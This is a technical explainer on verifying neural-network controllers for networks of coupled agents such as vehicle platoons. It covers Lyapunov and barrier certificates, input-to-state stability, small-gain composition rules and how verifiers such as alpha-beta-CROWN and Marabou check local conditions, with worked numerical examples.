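# Verifying neural controllers in large networks of coupled agents: decomposition and the transfer of certificates

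## Coupled agents, neural controllers and certificates

Vehicles in a platoon, drones in a formation and inverters feeding a power grid form networks of coupled agents, where each agent's next state depends on its own state and its neighbours' states. Engineers increasingly use a neural network to control each agent. Verifying the coupled system means proving that, from every state in a stated region, it returns to its target after a disturbance or never enters a forbidden state. The proof usually relies on a certificate, a function of the state that satisfies inequalities implying the desired property. Existing programs can check certificates for one agent with a handful of state variables. Dozens of coupled agents have too many variables for a single check, so researchers build the proof from local parts and reuse those parts where they can.

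### A platoon as the running example

Number the vehicles from the front. The state of vehicle i consists of its spacing sᵢ to the vehicle ahead and its speed vᵢ. For time steps k of length T, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, write the motion as

sᵢ(k+1) = sᵢ(k) + T·[vᵢ₋₁(k) − vᵢ(k)]

vᵢ(k+1) = vᵢ(k) + T·uᵢ(k)

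where uᵢ is the acceleration, which a neural network computes from the states of the vehicle and its neighbours. The first equation carries the coupling. With T = 0.1 seconds, a vehicle at 20 m/s behind one at 18 m/s loses 0.2 m of spacing in the next step, whatever its own controller does in that step. Who counts as a neighbour depends on the design. In the truck platoon of Zhang, Xiu and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Neural Certificates for Networked Dynamical Systems*, each truck measures its distance to the truck in front and to the truck behind, and so has two neighbours and three state variables.

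Let x denote a state, x⁺ the next state and π the controller. Substituting the controller into the dynamics gives the closed loop, x⁺ = f(x, π(x)), which has no free input. An equilibrium is a state that the closed loop maps to itself. For the platoon, it is the state in which all vehicles drive at the same speed, at the desired spacing, with zero acceleration. For convenience, we measure x as the deviation from that state, so the equilibrium is x = 0.

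### Stability and safety

An equilibrium is stable if trajectories that start close enough to it stay as close as one likes, and asymptotically stable if they also converge to it. Proving this directly would mean following infinitely many trajectories for ever. A Lyapunov function V replaces that task with inequalities about single steps:

V(0) = 0, V(x) > 0 for every other x, and V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) for some κ between 0 and 1.

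A simple example is a follower that can set its speed directly and drives behind a vehicle moving at constant speed. Let x be the spacing minus a desired 20 m, and u the speed of the vehicle ahead minus the follower's, so that x⁺ = x + 0.1u. The rule u = −x makes the follower drive 1 m/s faster than the vehicle ahead for each metre of excess gap, and the closed loop is x⁺ = 0.9x. With V(x) = x², V falls by 19 per cent at each step, to 0.81x², so the inequality holds with a margin for κ = 0.1. From an error of 2 m, V falls from 4 to 3.24 and then to 2.62.

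The inequality must hold in some region, but holding throughout a box of states does not guarantee that trajectories stay in the box. Suppose V(x) = x₁² + 100x₂² and the box contains all states with both coordinates between −1 and 1. A step from (0, 1) to (2, 0.5) lowers V from 100 to 29 but leaves the box, and nothing has been proved outside it. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, therefore require that from every state in the box with V below a threshold ρ, V decreases and the next state lies in the box. Trajectories that start in that set then never leave it, and they converge. This condition can certify a larger region than the older practice of taking the largest level set of V that fits inside the box. In their two-dimensional version of the rule above, the older practice certifies only a circle of radius 1, or 79 per cent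 of the square, although every trajectory that starts in the square converges.

When agents are coupled, a neighbour's behaviour can increase an agent's Lyapunov function V. For example, if the vehicle ahead suddenly drives 2 m/s slower while the follower is exactly at its target, the next error is −0.2 m and V rises from 0 to 0.04. No Lyapunov function of the follower's state alone can fall at every step in such a case, so the local inequality has to account for the neighbour's effect.

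Safety means that no trajectory from an allowed starting state ever reaches a forbidden one. A barrier function h proves it. It is non-negative exactly on a safe set, and in discrete time it satisfies

h(x⁺) ≥ (1 − α)·h(x) whenever h(x) ≥ 0, for some α between 0 and 1.

If h is non-negative at one step, it is then non-negative at the next. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, a survey by Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), uses the opposite sign, with h at most 0 on the safe set. For the simplified follower, suppose spacings below 5 m are forbidden, and let h be the spacing in metres minus 5. The closed loop gives h(x⁺) = 0.9h(x) + 1.5, which satisfies the inequality with α = 0.1. At a spacing of 6 m, h is 1 and its next value is 2.4, while the inequality requires at least 0.9.

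The same h fails for the platoon equations given at the start. At a spacing of 5.5 m, with the follower at 20 m/s and the vehicle ahead at 10 m/s, the next spacing is 4.5 m. No acceleration can prevent this, because acceleration affects the spacing only one step later. A working barrier function must also depend on both speeds and the available braking, and finding one by hand soon becomes hard.

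### Learned controllers and learned certificates

Controllers designed from equations are easier to analyse, but they depend on an accurate model and can be ineffective or overcautious where the dynamics are complex or uncertain. Zhou and colleagues give this as the reason neural controllers have spread in these systems. A platoon should be string stable, meaning that disturbances do not grow as they pass from vehicle to vehicle. Zhou and colleagues disturbed a simulated platoon under a controller trained by reinforcement learning. The largest ratio between the speed errors of successive vehicles was 1.0011 for oscillations of 4 m/s but 4.6 for oscillations of 7 m/s at the same frequency, so a test at the smaller amplitude alone would have given little warning of the larger growth.

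Lyapunov functions are more than a century old, but for most of that time there was no general way to find one. Sum-of-squares programming automates the search when the dynamics are polynomial, but it scales poorly with dimension. Dawson and colleagues trace the use of neural networks in this search to a 1994 proposal by Prokhorov. In 2018, Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause developed one of the first practical versions, which trained a Lyapunov function for a given controller. In 2019, Chang, Roohi and Gao first trained a controller and its Lyapunov function together.

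A neural certificate is a certificate represented by a trained network. To train it, one first writes each condition as c(x) ≤ 0. For the decrease condition, c(x) = V(x⁺) − (1 − κ)·V(x). One then samples N states xⱼ and adjusts the weights to minimise the average of max(c(xⱼ), 0), which is zero when no sampled state violates the condition.

A loss of zero shows that the conditions hold at the samples, but not between them. Suppose that the simplified follower's rule is a network that wrongly outputs zero near x = 0.5, so that the decrease condition fails on an interval 0.001 wide. A vehicle that starts at 0.5 stays there for ever. Yet the probability that 1,000 random samples from the range −1 to 1 all miss the interval is about 61 per cent. More samples solve this problem in one dimension but not in many. Ten thousand points form a grid with 100 points per axis in two dimensions, but give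 fewer than two per axis in the 15 dimensions of Zhang and colleagues' five-truck platoon. A grid does yield a proof if one can also bound how fast c changes between its points, but 100 points per axis in 15 dimensions would require 10³⁰ evaluations.

Zhang and colleagues trained on five trucks and simulated 100, with lower tracking errors than the controllers they compared against. Despite these results, they describe their certificate functions as only candidates because they had not verified them.

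### Verifiers and counterexamples

A verifier is a program that checks the whole region at once for a state that violates the inequality. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) describes this check as a query that is satisfiable if such a state exists, and that state is a counterexample. If the query is unsatisfiable, the property holds.

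One widely used verifier is alpha-beta-CROWN, the subject of a tutorial by Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. It first searches for a counterexample by gradient descent. If it finds none, it computes a guaranteed lower bound on the quantity that should be positive. If the bound is inconclusive, it splits the region and tries again on each piece.

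The simplified follower shows why splitting helps. To prove that V decreases for all x between 0.5 and 1, one can bound V(x) and V(x⁺) separately. Over the whole interval, V(x) is at least 0.25 and V(x⁺) is at most 0.81, so the decrease is at least −0.56, which does not prove that it is positive. On the piece from 0.5 to 0.55, V(x) is still at least 0.25 but V(x⁺) is at most 0.2451, so the decrease is positive. Ten pieces of that width settle the whole interval. The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN bounds the two terms jointly, by linear functions, and needs fewer pieces. Near the equilibrium the true decrease shrinks to zero, so in practice one leaves out a small neighbourhood or allows a small tolerance. If time runs out before every piece is settled, the verifier returns "unknown".

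Counterexamples are also useful training data. In counterexample-guided training, one trains a certificate, often together with the controller, and then runs the verifier. One adds any violations it finds to the data and retrains, repeating the process until the verifier finds none. Zhou and colleagues add 20 slightly perturbed copies of each counterexample so that the network also learns the region around it. Training took two rounds for their platoon, three for their drone formation and six for their microgrid, a small power network. The loop is not guaranteed to end, and they cap it at 100 rounds. Li and colleagues add that this method often needs a carefully chosen starting point and can produce networks that are hard to verify. They instead train directly on the verifier's bounds, which for a planar quadrotor gave a model they could verify five times faster.

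### Why one check for the whole network fails

The platoon can in principle be treated as one large system with one Lyapunov function, but verification gets harder as the number of inputs grows. With two state variables per vehicle, the verifier has 20 inputs for ten vehicles and 100 for 50. Halving the range of every input once produces about a million boxes for ten vehicles and about 10³⁰ for 50.

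A smarter verifier does not have to split like that, but verification is still hard in the worst case. Most of these networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once the set of active units is fixed, the network is a linear function that linear programming handles quickly. The hard part is choosing which units are active. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, repaired gaps in an earlier proof by Katz and colleagues and showed that deciding whether a violating input exists is NP-complete, even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. No known algorithm solves such problems in polynomial time in the worst case. For certain graph neural networks, verification is even undecidable, according to *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023).

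Coupling gives a controller more inputs, which increases the number of patterns that can occur. A layer of 64 units, the width that Zhou and colleagues use, can realise at most 2,081 patterns on two inputs, 679,121 on four and about 3 × 10¹⁶ on 20. The number of inputs acts as an exponent. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives a reason to think that this is unavoidable. It converts the problem of finding k mutually connected nodes in a graph, one of each colour, into a question about a two-layer network whose number of inputs grows only linearly with k. For every known algorithm that solves the graph problem, the exponent in the running time grows with k.

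These are worst-case results, and a particular platoon may be easier than the worst case. But even finding a candidate certificate for the whole network becomes difficult in small networks. In the simulations of Zhang and colleagues, a reinforcement learner guided by one Lyapunov function for the whole network received the highest reward of any method on five microgrids. On four drones, its reward was 41, compared with 1,714 for their local certificates. They attribute the drop to the difficulty of finding a correct global function.

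### Splitting the proof and reusing its parts

The sparse couplings in these networks suggest two remedies. The first is to give each agent its own Lyapunov function and check an inequality that involves only that agent and its neighbours. For a vehicle that reacts to the one ahead, each check involves four state variables, plus any disturbance, whether the platoon has five vehicles or 500, and only the number of checks depends on the platoon's length.

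Such local proofs may not be enough to show that the whole network settles. Two vehicles that would each settle behind a steady neighbour can still push each other further and further from the target if each reacts strongly enough to the other. A small-gain condition rules this out by limiting the strength of these influences.

The second remedy is to reuse certificates. Most vehicles in a long platoon have the same dynamics, controller and kind of neighbours, so one verified certificate might work for all of them, or for another platoon. Splitting alone does not remove the need for reuse. When Zhou and colleagues trained and verified networks in full, without reuse, they reached their four-hour limit with 50 vehicles, with six drones and with ten inverters.

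The simplified follower gives a first idea of how similar a second system must be for a certificate to be reused. Suppose another vehicle runs the same rule but achieves only 60 per cent of the commanded speed difference. Its closed loop is x⁺ = 0.94x, so V is multiplied by 0.8836 at each step. The inequality with κ = 0.1 allows a factor of up to 0.9, so the first proof had enough slack for the certificate to still hold. At 50 per cent the factor is 0.9025 and the certificate no longer applies, even though that vehicle also converges to its target.

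## How local conditions combine into a guarantee for the network

An agent's neighbours keep moving, so its local proof must bound their effect on it. This bound usually takes the form of input-to-state stability (ISS), which Sontag introduced in 1989. A composition rule then combines the bounds into a statement about the whole network. Work on neural certificates uses three such rules, which compare the agents' Lyapunov functions through a maximum, a matrix, or the sum of each agent's gains.

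### Input-to-state stability

Let D be the largest disturbance that acts on a system. The system is ISS if its state at every step k satisfies

|x(k)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, k) + μ(D)

The term β grows with the initial error and decays to zero as k increases. The term μ grows with D and is zero when D is zero. *Input-to-state stability meets small-gain theory* (Mironchenko, 2024) describes β as the transient and μ as the lasting deviation from the target.

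The simplified follower is ISS. Let w be how much faster the vehicle ahead drives than the follower assumes. The closed loop is then x⁺ = 0.9x + 0.1w, and iterating this gives |x(k)| ≤ 0.9ᵏ|x(0)| + D, where D is the largest |w|. If the vehicle ahead always drives 2 m/s slower than assumed, the gap settles at 2 m too short, and the error decays to zero once the assumption is right again.

A Lyapunov function can prove ISS if its inequality includes a term for the disturbance. With V(x) = |x|, the follower satisfies V(x⁺) ≤ 0.9V(x) + 0.1|w|. One can also write the condition as an implication, in which V falls whenever it exceeds |w|. Sontag and Wang proved in 1995 that, under mild conditions, a continuous-time system is ISS exactly when it has such a function. In a network, the neighbours' states take the place of w.

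### Why stable agents can form an unstable network

Most of the theory is in continuous time, where ẋ and V̇ denote rates of change along a trajectory. Mironchenko gives an example of two agents:

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₂x₁²

ẋ₂ = −x₂

The first agent converges to zero from any starting point if the second stays at zero, and the second converges to zero whatever the first does. Yet from x₁ = x₂ = 2, the first state reaches infinity after about 0.35 time units, when x₂ has only fallen to 1.4. The first agent is stable by itself but not input-to-state stable (ISS), because even a small constant x₂ drives it to infinity from a large enough starting point.

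Requiring ISS of both agents removes this failure when influence runs only one way, but a loop can still be unstable. For example, in the loop ẋ₁ = −x₁ + 2x₂ and ẋ₂ = −x₂ + 2x₁, each agent is ISS, but from x₁ = x₂ = 1 both states grow like eᵗ because each pushes the other up faster than it decays. With 0.5 in place of 2, both states shrink like e⁻⁰·⁵ᵗ. A small-gain condition distinguishes the two cases.

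### The maximum form

In the loop above, V₁ = |x₁| falls whenever V₁ > 2V₂, and V₂ falls whenever V₂ > 2V₁, so both gains are 2. For two agents with gain functions γ₁₂ and γ₂₁, the small-gain condition is γ₁₂(γ₂₁(s)) < s for every s > 0, which means that an influence must be smaller after travelling once around the loop. The product of the gains here is 4, so the condition fails. With couplings of 0.5, the product is 0.25 and the condition holds.

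One of the gains may exceed 1. For example, gains of 4 and 0.2 have a product of 0.8, and the function V = max(V₁, 4.5V₂) proves stability. When V₁ is larger, V₂ is at most V₁/4.5, so 4V₂ is below V₁ and V₁ falls. When 4.5V₂ is larger, 0.2V₁ is at most 0.9V₂, so V₂ falls. Any factor between 4 and 5 would work in place of 4.5.

Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth (2009), in *Small Gain Theorems for Large Scale Systems*, extend this to any finite number of agents. Without external disturbances, the local condition is

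Vᵢ(xᵢ) ≥ maxⱼ γᵢⱼ(Vⱼ(xⱼ)) implies that Vᵢ falls.

The network is stable if the gains around every closed loop of agents compose to less than the identity. The proof needs an increasing scaling function σᵢ for each agent, with σᵢ(r) > maxⱼ γᵢⱼ(σⱼ(r)) for every r > 0. The Lyapunov function of the network is then

V(x) = maxᵢ σᵢ⁻¹(Vᵢ(xᵢ)).

Suppose agent i attains this maximum, with value r. Then Vᵢ = σᵢ(r), while every other Vⱼ is at most σⱼ(r). The scaling functions are chosen so that Vᵢ is larger than all the gain-scaled values of the other agents, so the local condition applies and Vᵢ falls. If several agents tie, all their values fall, and so does V. The theorem guarantees that suitable scaling functions exist but gives no formula for them. Dashkovskiy and colleagues construct them by hand for three agents and refer to a numerical algorithm for more.

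Zhang and colleagues use a simpler version, their Lemma 1, which they adapt from a 2011 result by Liu and colleagues. They require each gain function χᵢⱼ to satisfy χᵢⱼ(a) < a by itself, so every loop passes and the plain maximum of the Vᵢ works. The inequality for agent i is

Vᵢ ≥ max χᵢⱼ(Vⱼ) over its neighbours j implies V̇ᵢ ≤ −αᵢVᵢ, with αᵢ > 0.

The earlier result compared Vᵢ with every agent in the network. Comparing it only with neighbours makes the condition local and allows transfer to larger networks. The pair with gains 4 and 0.2 fails the simpler version but passes after V₂ is replaced by 4.5V₂. A training procedure that learns the functions can find such a scaling by itself.

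The lemma is sound, but its platoon example cannot satisfy its conditions. Zhang and colleagues define a truck's goal as equal distances to the trucks in front and behind, at any speed. Suppose all trucks are evenly spaced and one drives at 22 m/s between two others at 20 m/s. Every Vᵢ is zero, so the lemma implies that they all stay at zero. But the spacing becomes uneven at once, whatever the truck's acceleration, so no functions Vᵢ can meet the conditions for that goal. Adding a common target speed to the goal removes the contradiction.

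### The matrix form

The second rule bounds each rate of change by a weighted sum instead of using an implication:

V̇ᵢ ≤ Σⱼ Λᵢⱼ Vⱼ, or in vector form V̇ ≤ ΛV.

The diagonal entry Λᵢᵢ is normally negative and describes how fast agent i recovers. The other entries describe the influence of its neighbours. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and Yang, 2026) requires the matrix Λ to be Metzler (no entry off the diagonal is negative) and Hurwitz (all eigenvalues have negative real parts). For the loop with couplings of 2, the eigenvalues are 1 and −3, so the test fails. With couplings of 0.5, they are −0.5 and −1.5, so the test passes.

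For a Metzler matrix, the Hurwitz property guarantees a list of positive weights p such that every entry of pᵀΛ is negative. Write these entries as −cᵢ. The weighted sum of the local functions then satisfies

d/dt Σ pᵢVᵢ ≤ −Σ cᵢVᵢ ≤ −m Σ pᵢVᵢ, where m is the smallest ratio cᵢ/pᵢ.

The sum therefore decays exponentially, at a rate that depends on the matrix. A single agent's function may rise for a while if the other agents' functions fall enough to compensate.

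The argument proves asymptotic stability, but not the printed theorem's claim that the state itself converges exponentially, because the conditions allow Vᵢ to be extremely flat near the target. For one agent with ẋ = −x³, the function V(x) = x²·exp(−1/x²), with V(0) = 0, meets all the conditions and satisfies V̇ ≤ −2V, but the error shrinks only like 1/√t. Exponential convergence follows if each Vᵢ also lies between two constant multiples of |xᵢ|².

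If Λ is Metzler and Hurwitz, a weighted maximum also works, because there are positive numbers sᵢ for which the maximum of Vᵢ/sᵢ always falls. The sum has the advantage of being smooth when the local functions are, whereas the maximum has kinks where two agents share the largest value. Grüne (2020), in *Computing Lyapunov functions using deep neural networks*, therefore uses a sum, in a version that allows nonlinear gains. He shows that the number of neurons needed to approximate such a function grows only polynomially with the number of state variables.

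### The row-sum form

The maximum argument has a gap in discrete time. An agent below the maximum can jump above it in a single step, and an implication that applies only to large values of Vᵢ does not exclude this. Zhou and colleagues, in their 2025 work on string stability, instead bound the next value in every case. For each agent i with neighbours Eᵢ and disturbance dᵢ, they require

Vᵢ(xᵢ⁺) ≤ Σ γᵢⱼ Vⱼ(xⱼ) + ψ|dᵢ|, summed over j = i and all j in Eᵢ,

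Σ γᵢⱼ ≤ 1 − ε, over the same j,

α₁(|xᵢ|) ≤ Vᵢ(xᵢ) ≤ α₂(|xᵢ|).

Here ε lies between 0 and 1, ψ is at least 0, and α₁ and α₂ are increasing functions that start at zero and grow without bound. The gains of one agent form a row of a matrix, hence the name row-sum. The network then has scalable ISS (sISS), meaning that the largest state error in the network obeys an ISS bound whose functions β and μ do not depend on the number of agents N.

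The proof follows the worst agent. Let M(k) be the largest of the values Vᵢ at step k, and D the largest disturbance on any agent at any step. Since every Vⱼ is at most M(k),

Vᵢ(xᵢ⁺) ≤ (Σ γᵢⱼ)·M(k) + ψD ≤ (1 − ε)·M(k) + ψD.

The right-hand side is the same for every agent, so it also bounds M(k+1). Repeating the step k times gives

M(k) ≤ (1 − ε)ᵏ·M(0) + ψD·[1 + (1 − ε) + … + (1 − ε)ᵏ⁻¹].

The sum in brackets is at most 1/ε, hence

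M(k) ≤ (1 − ε)ᵏ·M(0) + ψD/ε.

It remains to translate this into states. The upper bound gives M(0) ≤ α₂(largest initial error), and the lower bound gives |xᵢ(k)| ≤ α₁⁻¹(M(k)). For any a and b, α₁⁻¹(a + b) is at most α₁⁻¹(2a) + α₁⁻¹(2b), because a + b is at most twice the larger of the two. The ISS bound therefore holds with

β(s, k) = α₁⁻¹(2(1 − ε)ᵏ·α₂(s)) and μ(D) = α₁⁻¹(2ψD/ε).

N appears in neither function, which completes the proof.

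With ε = 0.1, ψ = 0.5 and D = 0.2, each step gives M(k+1) ≤ 0.9·M(k) + 0.1. The limiting value of the bound is 0.1/0.1 = 1.0. Starting from M(0) = 5, the bound falls to 4.6 after one step, 2.4 after ten and 1.02 after 50, whether the network has ten agents or 10,000. If Vᵢ is |xᵢ|, the final error is at most 1.0. The formula for μ gives 2.0 because splitting α₁⁻¹ into two terms introduces a factor of two.

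The theorem as printed does not require states to remain in their bounded operating regions. It assumes the inequality for Vᵢ only inside those regions, but the proof applies it at every step without showing that states stay there. This is the problem with boxes described earlier for a single agent. One remedy is to choose a threshold ρ ≥ ψD/ε such that every state with Vᵢ ≤ ρ lies in the region of agent i. If the network starts with M(0) ≤ ρ, the next value is at most (1 − ε)ρ + ψD, which is again at most ρ. In the numerical example, the region must therefore contain every state with Vᵢ up to at least 1.0.

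### When the guarantee depends on the number of agents

Consider a chain in which each agent reacts to the one before it and the one after it:

V̇ᵢ ≤ −Vᵢ + g(Vᵢ₋₁ + Vᵢ₊₁)

An agent at either end has only one neighbour, so the missing term is zero. The matrix has −1 on the diagonal and g next to it, and its largest eigenvalue is −1 + 2g·cos(π/(N+1)).

| Agents N | g = 0.4 | g = 0.5 | g = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
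| 2 | −0.60 | −0.50 | −0.40 |
| 4 | −0.35 | −0.19 | −0.03 |
| 5 | −0.31 | −0.13 | +0.04 |
| 10 | −0.23 | −0.04 | +0.15 |
| 100 | −0.20 | −0.0005 | +0.20 |

With g = 0.6, a chain of four agents passes the matrix test and a chain of five fails it, although every agent satisfies the same kind of local inequality. In a chain of four, each inner agent is next to an end agent, which is influenced from one side only. Longer chains have more agents that are influenced from both sides. Even the chain of four passes only narrowly, since its weighted sum is guaranteed to halve only about every 24 time units, compared with every 0.7 for an agent without neighbours.

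For the row-sum test, we advance the chain by a time step of 0.5. With g = 0.6 the inequality becomes Vᵢ⁺ ≤ 0.5Vᵢ + 0.3(Vᵢ₋₁ + Vᵢ₊₁), and the gains of an inner agent sum to 1.1. The test therefore fails for every chain of three or more agents, including the chains of three and four that pass the matrix test. With g = 0.4 the sum is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.9, so the test passes with ε = 0.1 at every length.

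At g = 0.5 the matrix test also passes at every length, so each finite chain is stable, but the guarantee weakens as the chain grows and no single bound covers all lengths. Suppose the inequality is an equality and a constant disturbance adds 1 to each V̇ᵢ. The values in the middle then settle at 30 in a chain of ten agents and at 2,550 in a chain of 100. With g = 0.4, the settled values never exceed 5 at any length.

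Even a network without feedback can lack such a bound. Let V̇ᵢ = −Vᵢ + 2Vᵢ₋₁, so that each agent reacts only to its predecessor. All eigenvalues are −1 however long the string is, and there are no loops to check under the maximum form. But if a disturbance holds V₁ at 1, V₂ settles at 2, V₃ at 4 and V₁₁ at 1,024. *Scalability in nonlinear network systems affected by delays and disturbances* (2020) points to a similar counterexample, in which perturbations grow without bound along a string of ISS agents as the string gets longer.

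The row-sum test can miss this growth if the Vᵢ are rescaled. Substituting Wᵢ = Vᵢ/4ⁱ gives Ẇᵢ = −Wᵢ + 0.5Wᵢ₋₁, which passes the test at every length when discretized with a small time step. But W₁₁ is about a four-millionth of V₁₁, so a small bound on W₁₁ still allows an enormous error. The theorem of Zhou and colleagues therefore gives bounds independent of N only if ε, ψ, α₁ and α₂ are the same for every network size, which checking a single network does not establish.

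This matters where operators add and remove agents. *A small-gain theory for infinite networks via infinite-dimensional gain operators* (Kawan and Zamani, 2021) describes infinite networks as a worst-case model for large finite ones whose stability may deteriorate as they grow. According to *Input-to-state stability of distributed parameter systems* (2023), the standard maximum-form conditions for finite networks do not ensure stability in infinite ones, even when the agents are linear. In the doubling chain, for example, every finite version satisfies the conditions, but the infinite version has no bound.

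### String stability

Researchers define string stability in several ways. Karafyllis, Theodosis and Papageorgiou (2025), in *Sufficient Conditions for String Stability*, require a bound on the size of each agent's output over the whole trajectory, in terms of the disturbances at the two ends of the chain plus a term for the initial state. The functions that multiply the end disturbances must be the same for every chain length, but the initial-state term may grow with the length. In sISS, both parts of the bound must be independent of N, and the effect of the initial state must fade over time.

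One application of these local conditions is a vehicle platoon in which each controller uses the distances to the vehicles ahead and behind, and their speeds. An earlier analysis of this controller required the leader's disturbances to stay below a bound that depended on the platoon's length and initial state. The new proof allows disturbances up to a constant size, whatever the length. The controller is defined by explicit equations, so a person could derive the Lyapunov function by hand.

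For neural controllers, Zhou and colleagues used the ratio of successive speed errors described earlier, which they call the error gain:

error gain = maxᵢ ‖vᵢ‖ / ‖vᵢ₋₁‖

Here vᵢ is the speed error of vehicle i, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares over time. A value of at most 1 means no vehicle has a larger speed error than the one ahead. Three controllers were compared under oscillations with a period of 15 seconds.

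| Controller | Error gain at 4 m/s | Error gain at 7 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 1.0011 | 4.6056 |
| Compositional ISS | 0.9954 | 1.1157 |
| sISS | 0.9931 | 0.9932 |

The second controller uses the method of Zhang and colleagues. Its result at 7 m/s is consistent with their lemma, because a network can amplify a disturbance before returning to its target. If every vehicle multiplied the error by a factor of 1.1157, an error of 1 m/s would grow to 3.0 m/s after ten vehicles. With a factor of 0.9932, it would shrink to 0.93 m/s.

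An sISS certificate does not by itself imply an error gain below 1. Suppose every second agent doubles the error it receives and the others reduce theirs to a quarter. The error then halves over every two agents, and dividing V by three for the agents that double the error gives a valid row-sum certificate at every length, but the error gain is still 2. The certificate bounds the worst error for all disturbances within the verified range. The error gain of 0.9932 is a separate finding about the simulated platoon at one frequency and amplitude.

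### What a failed test means

Small-gain conditions are sufficient for stability but usually not necessary. The chain with g = 0.6 shows the difference. Let each agent have one state, with Vᵢ = |xᵢ|, and consider two networks:

ẋᵢ = −xᵢ + 0.6xᵢ₋₁ + 0.6xᵢ₊₁

ẋᵢ = −xᵢ + 0.6xᵢ₋₁ − 0.6xᵢ₊₁

Both networks satisfy the same inequality for Vᵢ, and both fail the matrix test with five agents. The first is unstable at that length, and its fastest-growing pattern doubles about every 18 time units. The second is stable at every length. In the derivative of the sum of xᵢ² over all agents, each agent's influence on its successor cancels the successor's influence on it, so the sum decays like e⁻²ᵗ. The functions Vᵢ depend only on the size of a neighbour's error, not its sign, so the test must allow for the worst combination of signs.

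Karafyllis and colleagues apply two tests of their own to this family of chains. Let a be the coupling to the agent before, b the coupling to the agent after, and let each agent recover at rate 1. A test based on the size of each agent's response requires (|a|^(2/3) + |b|^(2/3))^(3/2) < 1. A Lyapunov test that includes the signs of the couplings requires |a + b| < 1. The chain with a = b = 0.4 fails the first test, with a value of 1.13, and passes the second, with 0.8. The chain with a = 0.6 and b = −0.6 also fails the first and passes the second, with values of 1.70 and 0. They explain that one neighbour may add energy to an agent while the other removes it, and that the first test does not account for the removal.

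The test can also fail because of the choice of local functions. The pair with gains 4 and 0.2 fails the simple maximum test with V₂ but passes with 4.5V₂, although the network is the same. Grüne also notes that the gains may be hard to estimate and that suitable local functions may be hard to construct. Training the functions and gains together, as Zhou and colleagues do, automates the search for them, but an unsuccessful search does not prove instability. Proving instability requires different evidence, such as a diverging trajectory or, for a linear network, an unstable eigenvalue of the actual dynamics.

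## Checking one agent and its neighbours with a neural network verifier

The row-sum theorem reduces a question about the whole network to one inequality per agent, plus bounds on each certificate. Each inequality has few inputs, so a verifier can handle it. The inequality must be written as a single function, which the verifier checks is non-negative everywhere in a box of inputs. Zhou and colleagues build this function from trained networks in their work on string stability.

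### Building the query

For a follower i that reacts only to the vehicle ahead, j = i − 1, the query has five inputs: the spacing and speed of i, the spacing and speed of j, and a disturbance dᵢ. Each input ranges over an interval around its target value. The computation has four steps.

1. The controller network computes an acceleration from the four state variables, and a clamp keeps it within the vehicle's limits.
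2. The dynamics model, a network trained on data from the real system, predicts the follower's next state x̃ᵢ⁺.
3. The certificate Vᵢ assigns a value to the follower's current state and another to its predicted state. Vⱼ assigns a value to the current state of the vehicle ahead.
4. The last step combines these values into

F = γᵢᵢVᵢ(xᵢ) + γᵢⱼVⱼ(xⱼ) + ψ|dᵢ| − δ − Vᵢ(x̃ᵢ⁺).

The local condition holds if F ≥ 0 throughout the box. The margin δ allows for errors in the dynamics model. F does not include the next state of the vehicle ahead, so the query can leave out the vehicle in front of that one.

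A second, smaller query checks that Vᵢ lies between the two increasing functions α₁ and α₂. Zhou and colleagues define Vᵢ as a network's output minus its output at the target. This makes Vᵢ zero at the target, but the verifier must still check that Vᵢ is positive elsewhere.

If the verifier proves both conditions for every agent, the composition rule applies. A counterexample is a list of five numbers. Because the box contains every combination of states, the counterexample may be one that the platoon never reaches. It may also violate only the margin, in which case the real vehicle could still satisfy the inequality at that point.

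The queries of different agents share functions. Vⱼ in the follower's query must be the same function as Vⱼ in the query for the vehicle ahead, so if training changes Vⱼ, the verifier has to recheck both agents.

### Training the gains with the certificates

Zhou and colleagues train the gains γ together with the certificates, then hold them constant during verification. They start from a matrix of unrestricted numbers and replace negative entries and entries for agents that are not neighbours with zero. They then multiply each row by (1 − ε)/sᵢ, where sᵢ is the sum of the row after this replacement.

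Suppose an agent has the raw values 1.2 for itself, 0.5 for the neighbour ahead and −0.1 for the neighbour behind. Setting the negative value to 0 leaves a sum of 1.7. For ε = 0.1, the rescaled gains are about 0.635, 0.265 and 0, which sum to 0.9. Because rescaling makes every row sum to 1 − ε, the small-gain condition holds throughout training, whatever the raw values are. Rescaling also raises the gains in rows whose sum is too small, which makes the local inequality easier to satisfy.

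The training loss penalises violations of the local inequality and of the bounds on Vᵢ, with small extra margins for both. When Zhou and colleagues also train the controller, a third term penalises deviations from the original controller to preserve its performance. The initial data set contains 30,000 state pairs.

The simplified follower shows why it helps to train the functions and gains together. Its closed loop is x⁺ = 0.9x + 0.1w, where w is now the speed error of the vehicle ahead. With certificates |x| and |w|, the gains must be at least 0.9 and 0.1, so their sum is at least 1, which leaves no room for ε. If the vehicle ahead uses 2|w| instead, a gain of 0.05 is enough in place of 0.1. Gains of 0.91 and 0.06 then sum to 0.97 and leave slack in the inequality. The vehicle ahead must pass its own query with the doubled function, and repeating this down a long platoon leads to the distorted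 scales described earlier.

### Case splitting

With these gains, and without a margin or disturbance, the follower's query is to prove that

F = 0.91|x| + 0.12|w| − |0.9x + 0.1w| ≥ 0.

A ReLU network can represent each absolute value exactly, since |x| = max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0). Zhou and colleagues name Marabou and alpha-beta-CROWN as verifiers that can decide such queries.

Marabou searches for a violation by cases. It treats the network as linear equations plus a choice for each ReLU unit between active and inactive. It first relaxes the undecided choices to linear inequalities. If even the relaxed problem has no solution with F < 0, no violation exists. Otherwise, it picks an undecided unit and examines the active and inactive cases separately.

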